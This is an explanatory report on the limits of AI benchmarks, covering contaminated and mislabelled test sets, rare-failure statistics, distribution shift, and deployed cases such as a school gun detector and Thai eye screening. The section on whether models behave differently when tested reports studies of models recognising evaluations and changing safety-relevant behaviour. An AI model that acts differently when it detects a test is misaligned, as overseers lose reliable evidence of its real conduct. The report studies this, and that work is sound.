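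Contamination can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to the software's makers adding such a setting around version 4.1. If all 31 solutions depended on memory, contamination added 6.2 points to the score, but some may have been lucky guesses or good inferences.

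The tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review code changes that had passed the tests, and reported that the maintainers would not have accepted many of them.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited it too. Leading models' scores on its public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after finding almost 30% of the tasks "broken", according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Expert review before release evidently doesn't guarantee a sound test.

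Leaked answers do not always change a score much. In a test of web searching, Anthropic found 11 questions that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Correcting a test's answer key can show whether a model is repeating memorised answers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a test in which models choose the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. Human reviewers corrected 211 of the published answers. A model that had memorised the old key should have lost points on those items, but GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5. This is good evidence that it was not repeating the old answers, and it also means the old key had marked many right answers wrong.

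### Wrong answers in the key

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used a trained network's probabilities to pick out labels that looked wrong, then showed each example to five crowd workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings, and was 5.8% for ImageNet.

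These estimates are low because the workers saw only the examples the software had flagged. When experts examined ImageNet pictures it had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which suggests a total closer to 20%. More than half of these additional problems were pictures that fit two labels, so their single label was incomplete rather than false.

Wrong labels in a test can raise or lower the measured error rate. If 60 of 1,000 test photographs are mislabelled, a network that identifies every object correctly scores 94%. Another network, which has learned the same labelling mistakes from its training data, gives the wrong label on all 60 and the right one on the rest. It scores 100%, although 6% of its outputs are false. If it gives those wrong labels high probability, they are confident false outputs that the test has counted as correct.

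Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this pattern in real networks. Across the whole of ImageNet, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 networks. But on the mislabelled pictures alone, the large network NASNet fell from first place to 29th after the correction, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The comparison may favour ResNet-18, because the researchers used the closely related ResNet-50 to propose the corrected labels. They saw a similar reversal in a second dataset, CIFAR-10, where they had used a different kind of network to propose the labels.

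Mislabelled pictures can therefore change which network is best if there are enough of them. Let N be the share of pictures that originally had a wrong label. A network's accuracy on the corrected test is

(1 − N) × accuracy on the other pictures + N × accuracy on the mislabelled pictures

If a large network is 2 points better than a small one on correctly labelled pictures but 20 points worse on mislabelled ones, the small network overtakes it once mislabelled pictures make up more than 2/22, or about 9%, of the test. In the real ImageNet data, 2.9% of the pictures were mislabelled, and ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when that share was raised to 9%. Company datasets are often less carefully labelled than ImageNet, so a developer who trusts the original labels could pick the worse network.

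*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures chosen because earlier models had failed on them. Choosing pictures this way also collects wrong labels, since a model that correctly identifies a mislabelled object appears to fail. Accepting corrected answers as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of its apparent errors were on pictures for which the original key had no correct answer. This lenient scoring still gave credit for answers that matched wrong original labels. Stricter scoring removed that credit and rejected 13% of the model's answers that the original key had marked right, because they named something that was not in the picture.

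Audits of language tests have found similar problems. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, contain errors. Later tests often reuse questions from earlier ones, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced some wrong answers to the datasets that developers had copied them from.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), a language model audited 612 medical questions. A second reviewer, told to defend the published answers, then re-examined each objection. Both agreed that 125 questions had problems, and removing these raised the accuracy of all twelve models studied by two to three points. No clinician had yet confirmed the findings, and models that share a mistake could wrongly reject a correct published answer.

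Audits like this tend to raise scores partly because they mostly check questions that models missed or disagreed on. Of the 612 questions checked here, 552 had been missed by all twelve models or had split the four leading ones. Only 60 were questions that every model had got "right". If an answer key contained a widespread false belief, models that repeated it would be marked right, so an audit focused on failures is likely to miss the errors in the key that conceal false outputs.

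### Whether models behave differently when tested

A test with a correct, secret answer key can still give a misleading result if the model behaves differently during it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked leading models which were which. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result in that study was an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

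Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three commercial model families they tested, the newest model did best. Some of this apparent skill may come from the choice of transcripts, because every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. The researchers asked the models about testing directly, so the results don't show how often models consider it unprompted.

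For recognition to hide false outputs, a model would have to notice the test without being asked and then make fewer false statements than it does in ordinary use. If r is the share of test questions it recognises, p_t its error rate on those and p_u its error rate in use, the measured rate is

r × p_t + (1 − r) × p_u

If a model has a 10% error rate but cuts it to 4% on the 80% of test questions it recognises, its measured error rate will be 5.2%. If recognition doesn't change its answers, the measured rate will still be 10%.

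The evidence that models can detect tests is much stronger than the evidence that detecting them affects factual accuracy. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from real ones in all six open models they examined. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that it had noticed a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, but it examined only one model's behaviour in depth.

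Most evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test concerns safety, such as whether a model complies with a harmful request or conceals what it is doing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which altering a model's recognition of a test changed such behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect differed between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements such as "this is a test" in the written reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model for misaligned behaviour because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

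Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, came closer to measuring false outputs. They gave one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording. The exam-like wording produced much longer reasoning but only limited or inconsistent gains in accuracy. Prompts that praised caution led to fewer confident wrong answers than prompts that praised competence. A test can therefore understate confident errors because its instructions encourage more caution than real users do, even if the model never recognises it as a test. The instructions in AA-Omniscience, for example, say that declining to answer is better than answering wrongly, which few chatbot users would say.

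Recognition could also raise the measured error rate. Most tests reward guessing, as an earlier section explained, so a model that has learned this might guess more often when a question looks like part of a test. Nobody has shown how large either effect is for factual questions in general. (A later section covers OpenAI's deployment simulation, which builds tests from real conversations.)

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

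There is good evidence that flawed test scores still put models in roughly the right order. Northcutt and colleagues found almost the same overall ranking after correcting ImageNet's labels, and the medical audit changed the order only by separating two models that had been tied. Models also kept largely the same order on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set discussed in a later section.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the model rankings before and after correction had a Kendall's τ of 0.90. This measure is the share of model pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped, so if there are no ties, 95% of pairs kept their order. Someone choosing between two models could reasonably rely on such a ranking unless the models' scores were close.

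Contamination threatens rankings more than random labelling errors do, because it depends on what each developer's training text contained. A model that has seen more of the answers can rank above a better one. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found contamination in models from three companies but did not measure how much it raised each model's score.

A test can rank networks perfectly and still understate their error rates. If three networks trained on the leaky hospital data had measured error rates of 2%, 3% and 4%, their rates on new patients might be 30%, 35% and 40%. The hospital would correctly choose the first network and expect 20 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 scans, but get 300.

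## How much a clean test run can show about rare failures

A test can have a correct, secret answer key and still be too small to catch rare failures. Suppose a network fails seriously once in 50,000 uses. A test of 10,000 cases has an 82% chance of containing no such failure, but a product used a million times a day will produce about 20 failures daily.

### The rule of three

If a network fails with probability p on each use and the test cases are independent, it gets through n cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, we set this probability to 5%:

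(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, developers who see no failures in n test cases can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean cases, that limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures a day if the system is used a million times a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, they would need three million clean cases.

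The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. It covers only failures that the grader detects. If the grader detects half of all failures, the limit on the total rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

The limit that a clean run places on the failure rate also depends on how many of the test cases are independent. Consecutive frames from one camera show nearly the same scene, so a day of video contains far fewer independent cases than frames. By the earlier estimate, the cameras in Baltimore County's schools produce 342 million frames a day. One day without a false alarm would put the false alarm rate below one in 114 million only if all those frames were independent.

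Asking a model one question thousands of times shows little about how it will answer the same question in other words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimated the probability that the open model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. It was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

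### Small errors over long tasks

Rare errors matter more when a task has many steps, as when a language model works as an agent. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 36.8%

To have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, a system needs an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 test steps without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is that low.

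Real steps are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Errors often cluster in hard tasks. Suppose that 90% of tasks never produce an error and that steps in the other 10% fail 1% of the time. The average error rate per step is still 0.1%, but about 90% of tasks finish without an error instead of 37%. For a given average, differences in difficulty between tasks always raise the share that finish without an error. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will also complete more tasks than the formula predicts.

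Agents may make errors more often as a task gets longer, in which case an error rate measured on short tasks understates the rate on longer ones. Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. The researchers manually reviewed failures on three tests of agents and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% resembled this pattern. Self-conditioning makes it harder to recover after the first error, but it does not change the chance of completing a task without errors.

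*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption that hasn't been confirmed. It finds that long tasks tend to end either well or badly off course, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. Developers therefore need to test complete tasks, each of which counts as only one case. Even 300 long tasks without a failure leave an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate.

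### Small regressions and benchmark noise

Developers also use tests to check that a new version is no worse than the old one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies from sample to sample, is then

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

for a score s on n questions. At 80% accuracy on 500 questions, it is 1.8 percentage points.

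Suppose the old version scores 80% and the new one scores 77% on a separate set of 500 questions. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.77 × 0.23/500) = 2.6 points

The drop is only about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about 12% of the time, so most developers would not treat it as evidence of a fault. But if the new version really is three points worse, it will make 30,000 more errors per million uses. A test of this size would detect such a drop, at the usual 95% standard, only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 2,900 questions for each version. (A later section describes regressions that Anthropic's tests missed.)

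Miller recommends giving both versions the same questions and comparing their answers question by question. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, then add almost nothing to the noise. The table shows three ways the score could fall from 400 right answers to 385.

| Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now | Standard error | Size of drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
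| 92 | 77 | 2.6 points | 1.2 |
| 40 | 25 | 1.6 points | 1.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.0 points | 3.0 |

The top row shows what we would expect if the two versions' results were unrelated, in which case pairing them doesn't help. Two versions of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, so their results should look more like the lower rows. In the bottom row, the same three-point drop is strong evidence of a regression.

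Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise from a language model's varying answers. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and further repetition can cut it by at most two-thirds in total.

Related questions make a test less precise than it looks. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one score roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

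### Forecasting from near misses

A test run with no failures can still provide information about rare ones, because some inputs may have come close to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures in a much larger deployment.

They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's reply to it shows a particular bad behaviour. A query with a probability of 0.03% will usually look safe in a test, but it carries more risk than one with a probability of 0.0001%. The researchers convert each probability p to a score:

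ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima, suggests that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. On the line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.8:

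| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Probability of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.0045% | Test |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.034% | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They forecast from small samples, then compared the forecasts with the highest probability found among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

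Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 72% of forecasts across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

The riskiest single query is only part of the danger. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n, the chance of at least one bad reply is

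1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

With 500,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, this is 99.3%, even though no single query looks dangerous.

The forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Developers can come closer to meeting this assumption by drawing test inputs from past use, as OpenAI does in the deployment simulation covered later. But even a random sample can miss a rare, dangerous kind of input, in which case the line reflects only the common kinds.

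In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. To reduce this error, they trained models so that their risks follow the line more closely, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Neither study forecast factual errors, so the accuracy of these forecasts for confident falsehoods is unknown.

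### The older argument from aircraft software

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear reactors faced the same problem decades ago. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. If the system only just met this standard, testers running one copy would wait an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

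A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is not excessive for an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Testing still takes a long time when faults are fixed as they appear, because common faults show up first and each remaining one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in six real programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that only another long run without failures can rule this out. The problem is worse for neural networks, because retraining can change a network's output on any input. Test cases that the old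 version passed are therefore weaker evidence about the new one.

Chatbots are easier to test than flight controls in one respect: developers can run many copies in parallel without waiting for real events, so asking three million test questions is feasible. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If a person needed two minutes to check each answer, checking three million would take 100,000 hours.

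Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what someone with no other knowledge of a system should expect after a clean run. If the system has worked for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will work for a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some number of hours without a failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one. The same rule applies to uses, so a system with 10,000 clean uses has about a 1% chance of getting through the next million without a failure.

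Other evidence can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that each kind has limits. If a company's last eight products all met the standard and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, which is far too low for an airliner. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real software and surroundings.

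Another approach is to run two separately built systems and rely on one to catch the other's mistakes. If each fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail together on one in a million. But some inputs are hard for any system. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each system independently fails on 10% of those and on nothing else. Each still fails on one input in 1,000, but both fail together on one in 10,000, 100 times as often. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to have this problem, and so is a chatbot that checks its own answers.

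### What targeted sampling can add

These arguments apply to testers who can only run a system and count its failures. Developers of a neural network can also alter it and examine its internal calculations. For example, they can use importance sampling, which deliberately makes a failure common and then corrects for the change.

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives output x, and q(x) the probability that an altered model does. Testers draw k outputs from the altered model and estimate the original failure rate as

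(1/k) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the outputs that fail

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 replies and the altered one fails once in five. If every failing output is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model, each failure counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. In 500 replies, testers would see about 100 failures, and their estimate of the original model's failure rate would be 100/(500 × 2,000), or one in 10,000. Seeing 100 failures from the original model would take about a million replies.

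Angell and colleagues added a pattern to models' internal activity that pushed the models towards the bad behaviour. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also estimated hallucination rates for two models, using 20 leading questions and another language model as the judge.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) started with two versions of a model, from before and after training meant to make a failure rarer. In one case, the failure was a line of code that could leak a secret through its running time. Each version typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs, so ordinary testing could not show whether the training had helped. The researchers reversed the training's effect on the model's word probabilities, pushed it further until the failure was common,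 and then worked back to an estimate of the original rate. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000 with about 1,000 labelled outputs.

Importance sampling can miss failures that the altered model does not make common. Suppose half of a model's false answers are invented dates and half are invented names, and the altered model produces only more dates. A modest sample may contain no invented names, in which case the estimate will be about half the true rate. If an invented name does appear, its weight may be so large that it dominates the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) identifies this poor coverage as a cause of unstable estimates.

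Searching for dangerous inputs can also miss rare failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used importance sampling to look for inputs that lead small models to a rare output. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), such searches often find no triggering input for the rarest outputs, and the estimate falls to zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure.

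All these methods require testers to specify the failure in advance and recognise it when it occurs. That is fairly easy for an unsafe line of code, which a program can detect, but harder for an invented football match.

Understanding how a network works internally might eventually reduce the need for samples. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, calculates how a distribution of inputs spreads through a network's layers, without running the network on any particular input. In its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, this method gave more accurate estimates than random sampling for simple, wide networks. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton describes the group's broader conjecture that a method based on a network's structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well. But the networks in the successful experiments had random weights, so the results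 do not yet provide failure rates for a trained chatbot or gun detector.

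## When the inputs in use differ from the test data

The rule of three and the forecasts in the previous section assume that test cases come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Developers can rarely ensure this, because they collect test data before release from available sources, while users send pictures, recordings and questions from other places and times.

### Three kinds of shift

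Write x for an input, y for its correct answer and P(x, y) for the probability of meeting that input with that answer. This probability splits into two factors in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between test and use, but the distribution of right answers for each input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* reports that clinics in Thailand's national eye-screening programme used cameras with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. If developers tested a network only on pictures from the best of these cameras, it would receive lower-resolution pictures in use, but the camera would not change whether a retina was damaged.

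In label shift, the mix of classes, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. A network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays will receive more positive cases in winter than in summer, but an infected lung looks the same in both seasons.

In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, so P(y | x) differs. In 2017, American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. A network trained on the old labels would wrongly classify a reading of 135/85 as below the threshold, even if the patients had not changed.

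Developers can sometimes use the old test results to calculate how a shift in inputs affects the error rate. If e_g is the error rate on group g and q_g is that group's share of the inputs in use, the error rate in use is the sum of q_g × e_g over all groups. Suppose the earlier network that fails on every night photograph also fails on 2% of daytime ones. If 1% of the test photographs show night scenes, its measured error rate is about 3%. If 30% of users' photographs show night scenes, its error rate in use is 31.4%. This calculation works only if the test includes some night photographs and the correct answers have stayed the same. Concept shift, in which the correct answers change, is especially hard to notice because the inputs can look the same as before.

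### Repeating the ImageNet collection

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a test set can change the inputs enough to lower a network's accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 pictures, ImageNetV2, by following ImageNet's original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in about the same period, and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original. The best network fell from 83% to 72%, which the researchers equate with losing about five years of progress.

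To find the cause, they split the change in error rate into three parts. L_S is the error rate on the original test set, and L_S′ is the rate on the new one. L_D and L_D′ are the true error rates on the distributions the two sets came from.

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The last bracketed term is sampling error, which is only about one point with 10,000 pictures. The first measures how far researchers had tuned their networks to the original test pictures. The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If this tuning explained the drop, they should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points, and the best network fell by 10.7.

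That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two collections of pictures. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, accuracy returned almost to its original level. Even a minor choice, such as how strictly to screen photographs, can therefore change a network's accuracy by ten points or more.

### Chairs on their backs

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, deliberately changed the inputs. ImageNet mostly shows objects the usual way up, from familiar angles and against typical backgrounds. The researchers recruited 5,982 people to photograph household objects at home, and software picked the room, the viewpoint and one of 50 rotations at random. They discarded about half the pictures and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. The pictures were easy in other ways, with the object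 near the centre and little or nothing in front of it.

On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. One of them, ResNet-152, got 29% right, while people got about 95% in a preliminary check. Accuracy varied by about 15 points with the background, 20 with the rotation and 15 with the viewpoint. Keeping only the pictures with favourable backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints restored most of the lost accuracy. Retraining ResNet-152's last layer on 16 ObjectNet pictures per class raised its score to only 45%.

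Later networks do far better. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web pictures, got 72% on ObjectNet. An older network that matched CLIP's 76% on ImageNet got 33%. In 2022 Google reported 83% for a network called CoCa, less than four points below its ImageNet score. Broader training data therefore removed most of the 40-point drop seen in networks trained on ImageNet alone. A developer whose users send X-rays or security footage can't assume the same improvement, because captioned web pictures may include few such images.

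### When test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Although every network did worse on ImageNetV2, they kept almost the same order, and one formula described them well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A network that scores 80% on the original test should score about 69% on the new one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similarly strong correlations for satellite images, wildlife camera pictures and several other shifts. The correlations held across network designs, training settings and amounts of training data. They are the best argument for continuing to rely on ordinary tests, because work that raises the test score usually raises accuracy in the new conditions too. Developers who have measured several networks in both conditions can also predict how far the next one's accuracy will drop.

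To fit such a line, developers need labelled pictures from the new conditions, which they often lack. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to do without them. The share of pictures on which two networks give the same label often follows nearly the same line as accuracy, and counting agreements requires no right answers. In a simplified example, one pair of networks agrees on 90% of the test pictures and 78% of the pictures from a new camera. Another pair agrees on 80% and 61%. The line through these two points is

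new = 1.7 × test − 75

so a network with 95% accuracy on the test should get about 86.5% right with the new camera.

The relationship has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial distortions and for a set of tissue images. CLIP does not fit the older networks' line. It only matched one of them on ImageNet but beat it by about 40 points on ObjectNet. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that the correlation can turn negative, so networks with higher test accuracy do worse after the shift. Wrong labels in the data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this.

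A small linear model shows how irrelevant features can do damage that a test doesn't reveal. Suppose the real evidence contributes +1 to the score of every picture of a gun and −1 to the score of every other picture, and the model answers "gun" when the total is positive. To fit some mislabelled training pictures, it has also acquired weights of 0.002 on 1,000 irrelevant features. In the test data, these features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Their contributions nearly cancel, typically leaving about 0.06, and the model gets every picture right. If a new camera lowers each of these features by 1, together they subtract 2, and guns now score about −1. A model that fits its training data more closely may gain a little on the test while acquiring more of these weights. (The next section explains why networks with equal test scores can differ in such hidden ways.)

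### How rare weapons make most alarms false

A detector can also perform exactly as well on every kind of picture as it did in the test and still produce mostly false alarms. All that has to change is the mix of classes. Suppose it detects 99% of weapons and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of pictures without one. If d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and π the share of pictures that show a weapon, the share of alarms that are correct is

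πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| Pictures that show a weapon | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

If one picture in 100,000 contains a weapon, ten million pictures include 100 with weapons. The detector finds 99 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of pictures with and without weapons would have seen one false alarm for every 990 correct ones.

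For half the alarms to be correct when weapons are this rare, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000, roughly the frequency of weapons. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would require testing 300,000 independent weapon-free pictures without a single false alarm.

The change in mix also makes the detector's stated probabilities wrong, even if they were calibrated on the test. If nothing but the mix has changed, the correction is

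odds in use = stated odds × (odds of a weapon in use / odds of a weapon in the test)

In a test where half the pictures show a weapon, a calibrated confidence of 90% means the odds that a picture shows one are 9 to 1. If only one picture in 100,000 shows a weapon, the same output means odds of 9 to 99,999, or about one chance in 11,000. Developers can easily correct for this, but only if they know how common weapons are where customers use the product.

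### What the Baltimore County figures show

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published figures on Omnilert after the alert at Kenwood High School in October 2025. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software initially flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures apply to the same period, fewer than 4 in 10,000 flagged objects required a police call.

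Four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They cite the inspector's report as evidence that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, but the report's finding is narrower, because some of the alerts that needed no police showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also do not give a false alarm rate as calculated above, which would require counting all the frames the software did not flag.

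We would expect few alerts to need police when guns are very rare, but rarity may not fully explain the low share. Omnilert may deliberately flag doubtful objects because people review them. The cause of the Kenwood alert is also only partly known. The inspector blamed the student's hand and the object's position and reflective properties. The network may also have seen too few hands holding shiny packets in training, but confirming this would require the company's training data.

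According to the lawsuit, the software gave the object a 90% probability of being a gun. If Omnilert had calibrated that figure on pictures, half of which showed guns, the correction above would reduce it to about one in 11,000. The company may well have used a different mix, so this illustrates how much the mix can matter and is not an estimate for Kenwood.

The students describe a much larger police response than a search of one boy. According to the complaint, as Simpson (2026) summarises it in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the four students and handcuffed them all. A few weeks after the Kenwood alert, another alert led police to search Parkville High School, where they found no weapon, WMAR reported in *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. However,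 in the statement from Baltimore County Public Schools, a county councilman said that the district and police had shared examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes.

Omnilert could reduce false alarms by raising the probability needed for an alert, but the software would then miss more guns. In May 2026 a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued the company, alleging that its software was running but did not identify the gunman's pistol before the first shots. The student also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility limit detection. These conditions can all differ between test pictures and inputs in use. No court has found the allegations to be true.

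### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, gave no result for unfamiliar inputs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed nurses. The system was needed because Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes, and a result could take ten weeks.

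Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article. The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken in clinics. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse poor ones, but nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose pictures it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought the picture showed no disease. Slow connections added to the delay because each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

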